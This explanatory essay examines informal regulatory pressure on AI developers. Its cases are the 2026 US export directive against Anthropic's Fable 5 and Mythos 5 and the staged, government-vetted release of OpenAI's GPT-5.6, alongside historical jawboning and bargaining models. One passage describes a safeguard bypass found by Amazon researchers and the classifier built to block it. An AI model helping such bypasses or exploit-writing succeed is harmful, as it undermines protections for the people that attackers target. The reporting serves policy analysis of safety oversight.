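# Informal regulator pressure as a tool of AI safety governance

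## What informal regulatory pressure is

Informal regulatory pressure is an official's attempt to change what a company does by request, warning or negotiation, without a binding rule or order. In June 2023, for example, Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the European Union, that it would launch its chatbot Bard in the EU that week. The commission said publicly that it had received neither a detailed briefing nor an assessment of the privacy risks, and Google called off the launch, as Silicon Republic reported, although no order forbade it. Google released Bard in the EU a month later, after making changes that the commission described as more transparency and new user controls, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023).

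The practice has three features. The pressure comes from an official, such as a regulator, a minister or a White House adviser. The official's actions do not bind the company, so a refusal does not in itself break any law. And the official wants a change that the company would not otherwise have made at that time. It is often hard to establish what a company would otherwise have done. In the Bard case, the evidence on timing is fairly good, because Google had named a launch week and then missed it. The new user controls are harder to attribute to the pressure, since Google may have planned some of them anyway.

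*Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) describes officials who use informal means to get what they "either cannot or do not want to compel". Being unable to compel something is quite different from not wanting to. The Irish commission had legal powers over Google's use of personal data and did not need to use them. An official without such powers is asking for something the legislature never authorized anyone to demand, and much of the criticism of informal pressure concerns such cases.

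### From advice to order

Officials have a range of instruments, and each shades into the next.

- Advice leaves the decision with the company. After Google renamed Bard as Gemini, the Irish commission recommended further changes to it, as Business Post's *How the Irish data protection watchdog made Google change its AI chatbot* reported.
- A request asks for something specific. In a letter to Google in June 2023, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), asked for copies of any privacy risk assessments the company had made for Bard or for PaLM 2, the language model underneath it.
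- A warning adds a consequence, which the official may state or only hint at. In June 2026, according to a source cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, Washington cautioned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, against releasing its GPT-5.6 model without approval.
- An undertaking is a specific promise that a company gives a regulator, usually to end or avoid formal action. In 1918, amid concern that British banking was becoming too concentrated, the banks agreed to seek Treasury approval for all further mergers. No law required this, but the number of mergers fell.
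- A formal order binds the company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two models built by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline, Fortune (2026) reported.

Whether an official message is called a request or a warning is a poor guide to how much pressure it puts on a company. In a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Will Duffield places official demands on a continuum by how specific they are and how severe the accompanying threat is. He adds that people draw the line between a request and a demand subjectively. A polite request from an office that awards a company's contracts may well put more pressure on it than a stern warning from an office that has nothing to withhold. The background threat is the formal action that a company expects may follow a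 refusal, such as a law, an investigation, an export control or a lost contract.

### Self-regulation, soft law and lobbying

In pure self-regulation, a company or industry sets rules for itself without any official asking for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an internal policy on managing the risks of more capable models, began this way. Other cases are mixed. In July 2023 the White House secured safety pledges from seven AI companies. Five days later, four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The forum is self-regulation in form, but its founders had just negotiated with the government.

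Whether an official sought a particular change is a more useful test of informal pressure than whether companies fear regulation. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, sees an implicit threat behind voluntary commitments in general, because companies know that the government is watching and may act if they backslide. But most industries have some fear of future laws, so if that were enough, almost anything an industry did would count as a response to informal pressure.

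Informal pressure differs from soft law, which consists of published norms that nobody has to follow, such as codes of practice and technical standards. Anyone can read the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, and its text is the same for every company. Informal pressure usually concerns one company at a time and often happens in private, so a competitor may never learn what officials asked for.

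Lobbying runs in the opposite direction, from companies to officials. In May 2026, President Donald Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives, and he signed a narrower version on June 2 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Lobbying and pressure can take place in the same meeting. Axios reported that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions while the government tested GPT-5.6. Such experts can argue the company's case as well as supply information.

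### Steel, eyebrows and jawbones

The practice is much older than AI. In April 1962 United States Steel and other large producers raised their prices by about six dollars a ton, shortly after the industry signed a wage agreement that the administration had encouraged to keep prices stable. In *The President's News Conference* of April 11, Kennedy (1962) called the increase unjustifiable and said that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were examining the companies' actions, the Defense Department was reviewing its purchasing, and members of Congress were planning inquiries. The president also said that, with narrow exceptions, price decisions "are and ought to be freely and privately made".

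Two days later Bethlehem Steel, the second-largest producer, cancelled its increase. U.S. Steel followed within hours and the smaller firms after it, according to The Press' *Steel Inquiry After Price Retreat* (1962), which credited strong White House pressure. Competition is a rival explanation, because a firm that keeps its old price can take customers from those that raise theirs, and Time reported that Inland Steel had already declined to join the increase when Bethlehem retreated. Kennedy had said openly that he hoped a producer would hold out, so his appeal may have worked partly by encouraging one to do so. After the companies gave in, a Senate subcommittee still subpoenaed production cost figures from 12 steel firms, including some that had never raised their prices.

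Accounts also differ on what the companies had promised. Lakier describes Kennedy as holding them to an earlier agreement not to raise prices. Kennedy told reporters that the administration had asked neither the companies nor the union for any assurance, because that would have been improper. Without a written agreement, it is difficult to say whether the companies broke a promise or only disappointed the president.

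The Bank of England had no statutory duty to supervise banks until 1979. It relied instead on its standing in the City of London, Britain's financial center. Fildes (2021), in *A bank, not a study group*, recalls hearing that the Governor's eyebrows were the Bank's "nuclear threat" and that the City obeyed when the Governor raised them. In *Supervision and central banking*, a 1987 speech, the Bank's Deputy Governor said that two groups of firms let the Bank watch their business closely because they received privileges in return, such as access to the Bank. In August 1974, after a crisis among smaller lenders, the Bank extended supervision to nearly all deposit takers on a voluntary basis. The Deputy Governor doubted that the largest banks would have accepted this if the government had not soon promised legislation. Parliament acted on that promise nearly four years after it was made.

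Even with legal powers, the Bank of England preferred to raise problems with a bank's managers in person and kept formal directives as a last resort. The Deputy Governor denied that these informal requests worked only because the Bank had formal powers, and gave some of the credit to its authority as a central bank. This claim deserves somewhat less weight because the Bank wanted to keep its supervisory role, which critics had recently proposed moving elsewhere. The informal approach had also recently failed in public. When Johnson Matthey Bankers collapsed in 1984, the Bank struggled to persuade other large banks to join the rescue, and Parliament gave it stronger powers in 1987.

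Americans call informal pressure jawboning. According to the Cato Institute paper, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith traced the word to a Second World War price office that had no legislative authority and could only condemn offenders out loud. The word alludes to Samson, who kills a thousand men with the jawbone of an ass in the Book of Judges. The legal scholar Paul Verkuil, whom Lakier cites, says the steel affair made the word part of the political vocabulary.

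By about 1970, President Richard Nixon had abandoned jawboning, and Time's *The Economy* reported a lively argument over whether to bring it back. Arthur Okun, a former chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, took price figures as proof that it had worked. From 1966 to 1968, wholesale prices rose 1.7% a year in 15 jawboned industries, against 2.3% in most industries. In 1969, without the pressure, prices in the jawboned group rose 6%, against 3.5% for other industrials. But the 1969 jump also suggests that companies had postponed some increases rather than given them up.

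Nixon's staff had other objections. Labor Secretary George Shultz thought the practice unfair because it fell on visible, concentrated industries that were easy to reach. In a White House memo, *Jawboning vs. Backboning*, Safire (1969) complained that jawboning usually fails and, when it works, "rewards the greedy and penalizes the patriotic". A company that complies bears a cost that competitors who don't comply avoid.

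Today "jawboning" mostly refers to pressure over speech. The Knight Institute's research initiative, *Jawboning and the First Amendment*, applies the word to informal government efforts to change how social media platforms moderate content. Some writers, such as Duffield, use it only for inappropriate compulsion, while Lakier's definition also covers lawful pressure. The broader sense fits AI better because officials dealing with AI have often asked about a product's timing and safeguards rather than anyone's opinions.

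### Frontier models and the moment of release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software and answering scientific questions. Frontier developers are the companies that build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Official definitions of which models are covered vary. The White House commitments of 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than the existing industry frontier, as Ee and O'Brien point out. Trump's order of June 2026 instead bases its definition on cyber capabilities. It requires agencies to assess these capabilities through a classified process and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under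 a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether their models qualify.

Safety officials care about a model's release because control over the model loosens at that point. Before release, only the developer's staff and chosen testers can use it, but afterwards its users may include foreign spies and criminals. A company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did, but it cannot recall one after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download and modify.

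Officials tend to ask for either pre-deployment testing or a staged release. In pre-deployment testing, a government body or other outsider evaluates the model before its public release. A staged release gives selected users access first and the public access later. Testing alone leaves gaps, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledges that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. A staged release lets the developer watch real use while the number of users is still small.

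### Who does the talking

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute does similar work. Neither body licenses models, so its influence depends on what it finds and who else in government takes an interest.

White House offices have also approached companies directly. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a small group at first. The June order assigns work to several more agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and NIST, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government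 access* (2026). A company may therefore have to satisfy several offices at once, with no single official able to tell it the matter is closed.

Data protection authorities came to AI through the personal data that companies use to train and run their models. They can issue binding orders, but only about personal data. Ireland's authority matters most in the EU because it leads supervision of companies whose main European establishment is in Ireland. The Data Protection Commission (2025) reported that it regularly engages with companies before they launch products, so the exchange over Bard was unusual mainly because it became public.

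### The trouble with "voluntary"

Officials and companies describe much of this activity as voluntary. The word is accurate in that no rule compelled the companies to act, but it doesn't explain why they did. For example, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and wrote that it had shared their participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the group at around 20 companies and reported that the government had approved them. When OpenAI released the model more widely in July, Axios reported a "green light" from the administration, and a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have been legally free to release the model and still have waited until officials were satisfied.

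Licensing is de facto when companies in practice need official consent to release a product, although no law requires it. Whether that has happened depends on why companies wait, and a company may give more than one reason. OpenAI wrote in an announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, but it also attributed the phased release to its own uncertainty about how people might misuse the model. What a company wanted before it agreed is better evidence. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the company had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model".

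## How the US government came to review frontier models without a statute

The arrangement was only weeks old when Altman complained in June 2026 about the terms of GPT-5.6's release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Trump, on the first day of his second term, scrapped a Biden-era rule requiring AI companies to give officials their safety tests. No statute replaced it, but by the end of June 2026 one leading developer had withdrawn two models under a federal order, and another was sending officials the names of its prospective customers.

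The steps along the way differed a great deal in legal force.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic keeps its Mythos Preview model from the public | None (the company's own decision) |
| About May 1 | The White House opposes wider access to Mythos Preview | Informal |
| May 5 | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with three developers | Voluntary agreements |
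| About May 20 | Trump calls off the signing of a draft order | None |
| June 2 | Trump signs a revised order | Formal for agencies, voluntary for developers |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Formal |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected customers at officials' request | Informal |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions | Formal, in return for undertakings |
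| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | Informal (officials deny giving permission) |
| August 3 | The White House says its review framework is complete | Voluntary |

### From Mythos to a draft order

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems on its own. The company withheld it from the public over safety concerns and gave it to about 50 organizations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their software.

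Around the start of May, the White House said it opposed Anthropic's plan to extend the Mythos preview to another 70 organizations. It cited national security, and it also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. Officials were therefore partly protecting the government's own supply of a scarce product, which has little to do with preventing misuse.

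The government was divided over Anthropic at the time. About two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. But the White House was now drafting guidance to let agencies use its new models. According to the same article, White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on an early plan for an executive order on vetting new models. One option was a formal government review. Some officials preferred a system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block them.

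Government testing by agreement was also expanding. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the government test powerful models, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years.

The draft order was ready later that month, but Trump called off the signing around May 20, going by the dates in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The version he signed on June 2 was similar. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable changes. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer passed it to other trusted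 partners. The signed order reduced the limit to 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

### The order of June 2

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to lead the work. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using the classified tests of cyber capability described earlier.

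The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. In the text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A developer that went through every stage could therefore wait well over a month between giving the government access to its model and selling it to the public.

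The order binds federal agencies but not developers, so a company that ignored the framework would break no rule. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company unhappy with how officials handled its model could not sue under the order.

Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to an article on the legal site Just Security, Trump had little choice about this, because the order invoked no existing statute that would support such a requirement, and without one the courts would have blocked it.

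The disclaimer also covers only that section of the order, and a later provision preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used its existing authority over exports ten days later.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, one week after the order and well before the framework existed. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

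The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

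This was the most formal act in the sequence. An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of US export control powers for this kind of purpose. Lawyers disagree about whether those powers extend this far, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds that the export rules have to be strained to fit.

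A report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the directive. According to the administration's account in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised concerns about the bypass and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic, however, said that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

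Anthropic's description of the evidence changed somewhat over the next few weeks. On June 12, within hours of the order, it told customers that the demonstration had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

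In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. This cooperation before release gave Anthropic no assurance that the model could stay on the market. The company objected that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

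The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. It added that the government's earlier quarrel with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to hurt a company that officials disliked. But officials had just learned of a bypass in a very capable model already in public use, and a simpler explanation is that they chose export control because it was their quickest legal tool. Both motives could have played a part.

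### How Anthropic got its models back

The directive was formal, but no published procedure governed how to end it. InfoQ (2026) reported that David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue, after which the export control would be lifted and Fable would return to general release. Anthropic therefore had to work out with officials what would count as a fix.

In a June 26 letter that Axios saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models.

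Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to the company, the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment of the old safeguards is striking because another part of the same department had just ordered the model withdrawn.

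According to a Reuters account published by the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote in his second letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

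These promises are undertakings in the sense used earlier, since Anthropic gave them to end formal action. They go further than the directive, which concerned only two models, because the promise to cooperate on protocols extends to models that Anthropic has yet to build. That kind of cooperation was optional under the June 2 order, but Anthropic now faced a stated penalty for not cooperating.

The company published its own, longer list:

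- It would give designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards for those models.
- It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.
- It would work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

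The directive does not explain all of this. Anthropic wrote that the list combined existing work with new proposals, and that it had been talking to officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach in the June order. The new classifier is easier to credit to the government, because Anthropic trained it to block the technique described in the report that had prompted the directive.

Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Lutnick wrote in a post on X, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" was accurate for a model under export controls.

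### GPT-5.6, step by step

No directive covered OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing the model with the administration since before Anthropic took its models offline, and officials had already seen what it could do. They considered it about as capable as Mythos. OpenAI shared this view, according to a CNN story that CP24 carried as *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026).

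The request to limit the launch came from the White House's cyber and science offices, which wanted OpenAI to begin with a small set of partners that the government had approved. The Commerce Department was involved as well. On Wednesday, June 24, Lutnick spoke with Altman and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to the source. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. (The White House's earlier objection over Mythos concerned a preview already in use.)

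Altman told employees about the plan in a memo that The Information obtained, writing that the government was approving access "customer by customer". CNN dates the memo to Thursday, June 25, but Axios gives Thursday only as the day The Information published its story, so Altman may have sent the memo slightly earlier.

OpenAI announced the preview on Friday, June 26. Its public language was softer than Altman's had been with staff, saying only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But the company told Fortune that the initial users were customers the government had approved, and that OpenAI had shared names and the government had given feedback. OpenAI expected to expand the list the following week. The Next Web (2026) described the preview as the first American frontier launch under a government-managed access list.

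OpenAI's own safety rules didn't require it to restrict the model this much. The company wrote in its announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, fell below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous capabilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

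OpenAI also objected in writing that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company cooperated because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and because it hoped to develop a repeatable process with the administration. OpenAI stated openly that officials had changed its plans, which companies under informal pressure have rarely done.

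CAISI then tested the model. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross all took part in the talks, which OpenAI called a "collaborative back and forth". Altman said the company made "many changes" during the process. These could be anything from new safeguards to small adjustments, so his statement is weak evidence that the review made the model safer.

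Late on Tuesday, July 7, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would be open to everyone that Thursday. The release went ahead on July 9, after a limited preview of 13 days. Altman had told staff in his memo that he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks later", so the review took about as long as he had hoped.

It is less clear how long the government delayed OpenAI's release. Roytburg and Nolan reported that people working for OpenAI would spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before the wide launch. Some of that work could have delayed a full release even without the government's request, although the company may have planned it with the request in mind. Officials' influence is much clearer in the choice of customers, since companies don't ordinarily send their customer lists to the White House for comment.

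### "No such permission is required or granted"

The reports of a "green light" on July 7 and the White House's denial rest on different kinds of evidence.

The official who gave Axios the statement based the denial on law, citing the June 2 order and saying that all tests and meetings were voluntary and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official also said the order bars mandatory licensing, a slight overstatement, since the clause states only that the order's section on frontier models does not authorize it. Still, no known rule or directive required OpenAI to wait. OpenAI itself called its cooperation voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's position.

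The evidence that the government gave OpenAI a green light comes from reports of what people did. An unnamed source confirmed the clearance to Axios. Altman's memo described officials approving individual customers, and OpenAI told reporters much the same. Lutnick reportedly wanted approval from all the relevant parts of government. OpenAI then opened the model to the public only after CAISI finished additional testing. The unnamed source is the weakest evidence because outsiders can't check it. The memo is considerably stronger because Altman wrote it for staff, and it described an arrangement that the company disliked and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

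So both accounts are probably true. But the official didn't say what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model on June 26 without limits. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a competitor's model off the market in an afternoon.

### Is this a licensing regime?

Critics began using the word "licensing" well before the review of GPT-5.6 finished. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that an "informal" licensing regime had existed since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was "repurposing existing legal authorities into what is effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

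Ball and Iwry were describing somewhat different problems. Iwry's complaint fits the action against Anthropic, in which officials used a legal power for a new purpose. Ball's better fits the case of GPT-5.6, where officials used no legal power and it was hard for a developer to know what they wanted and when they would be satisfied.

Organizations with very different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published on the day of OpenAI's preview, argued that the June order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor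 that the administration's approach would likely be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's.

There is a reasonable case for the government's intervention. A source told Axios that the administration had not suddenly become more heavy-handed, and that it intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Models this good at finding software flaws were new, and the framework for reviewing them did not yet exist, so the government could either improvise or let them be released unreviewed. The review of OpenAI's model was over in two weeks. Some critics of the method supported the aim. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that the government may properly recall dangerous AI models, but called its handling of Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory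 process "grounded in technical facts".

An ordinary license comes with published criteria, an application procedure and usually a right of appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic had none of these, and by late June both were pressing the administration to write down a process for reviewing new models, according to Axios. They also had no single office to deal with. The White House had approached OpenAI, while the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic, and CNN reported that AI companies were confused about who was in charge. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy".

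"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6 between June 26 and July 9, because OpenAI widened access only as officials agreed. The term is less well supported for the American industry as a whole, since the evidence from that summer covers two companies and a handful of models, all with unusual cyber capabilities. Neither company tested what would happen if it refused a request.

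### The August framework

The framework was supposed to replace this improvisation. Agencies had until the start of August to finish it, and on August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through the text with invited companies. The officials did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

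Outsiders know about the contents mainly from people whom officials briefed. They told Axios that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the text doesn't clearly define either phrase. This sounds broader than the June order, which covers models based on cyber capability alone. The classified threshold may be more precise, but a company that hasn't seen it can't plan around it.

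During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Various administration officials would take part, so companies would apparently still lack a single point of contact, as they had in June. At the meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but any serious problem then turns up late, when the developer has already prepared a launch and a delay costs it the most.

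The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly places no restriction on them after release. This gap is odd on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open model. It makes more sense as economic policy, because officials were worried about competition from Chinese open models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI developers use and whose chief executive champions open models, also had staff at the August 4 meetings. The exclusion may not last. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at those meetings that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

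Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. Others might qualify but decline to take part. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

### After August

The first big test of the framework should have been GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI said surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. OpenAI began a phased rollout on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Phasing alone is poor evidence of a government request, even though the rollout resembles the staged release of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI may well stage launches for its own reasons. It had paused Astra about a month earlier because the model triggered the company's own safety protocols (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*),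 and at the end of September it pulled the release of GPT-6.1 amid security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). In June, OpenAI had announced that officials asked for the limits on GPT-5.6. Without a similar statement, an outsider has little basis for deciding whether the government shaped a launch.

Publishing the framework would at least have shown which steps a developer of such a model was expected to take. On September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not released it. It remained unreleased on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the system as de facto licensing. Conner listed several unsettled questions, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing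 models with other governments. The last question has practical importance for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June.

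## Why a company agrees to a request it could refuse

OpenAI accepted the terms of GPT-5.6's preview even though it disliked them and had no legal duty to agree. The standard economic explanation for such choices comes from research on pollution, because regulators have often asked companies to cut emissions voluntarily while threatening a law or tax if they didn't.

### The bargain behind a voluntary agreement

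The usual starting point is Segerson and Miceli's model in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator offers a company an agreement to cut pollution. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a cut by law. The company compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it passes, and accepts if the agreement costs no more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cost the company $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing. The company will accept any measure that costs up to $30 million. If the chance drops to 5%, its limit falls to $5 million. A less likely law therefore leads to a weaker agreement, although the company can announce a voluntary commitment in either case. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), an earlier version of the work, Segerson and Miceli found that a likelier law generally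 leads to a larger voluntary cut in pollution. If the law is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed.

They also found that when a regulator deals with a single company, there is always some agreement that leaves both better off. A company can often meet a goal more cheaply if it chooses its own method, and an agreement can spare the regulator some of the cost of a formal rule.

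Bargaining power determines who keeps this saving. In the invented case, suppose a measure costing the company $20 million would do as much good as a 30% chance of the law. Any measure costing between $20 million and $30 million then suits both sides. If the regulator can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the company will agree to a measure costing close to $30 million. If the company can make the offer, the measure will cost it about $20 million, and the public will gain no more on average than it would have from waiting for the legislature.

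Companies can also influence the threat of a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the chance of a law as depending on a contest between green and polluter lobby groups. A company that lobbies successfully against a bill can therefore expect easier terms from the regulator. Even so, the agreements in the model are more efficient than the pollution quota they replace.

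### What rivals change

The calculation is different for a company with competitors. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example of two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn a profit of $100. The regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16. If the firms miss that target, both will pay a tax of $4 per unit. The table shows each firm's profit, with Firm 1's first.

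| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If both firms take part, either can earn more by leaving the work to the other. If neither does, the tax reduces each firm's earnings to $64. In the stable outcome, one firm makes all the cuts and the other makes none. The industry still meets its target, but at a higher total cost than under the tax, because such deep cuts by one firm are expensive.

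A tougher target makes cooperation more likely to fail. If the regulator wants only 12 units, a firm that does all the cutting earns $36, the same as it would under the tax. It gains nothing by volunteering, so both firms may stay out.

This kind of free riding requires a threat to the whole industry. The export directive of June 2026 applied only to Anthropic, so good behavior by OpenAI would not have lifted it. Officials can avoid the free-rider problem by singling out one company, but this invites Shultz's complaint that jawboning is unfair.

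A company negotiating alone also can't rely on a tougher firm to win better terms. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) found that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the toughest one essentially determines the outcome, and the more accommodating firms benefit. OpenAI had no such help in June, when officials were negotiating over its model alone. The August framework may have been different, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all commented on the same draft.

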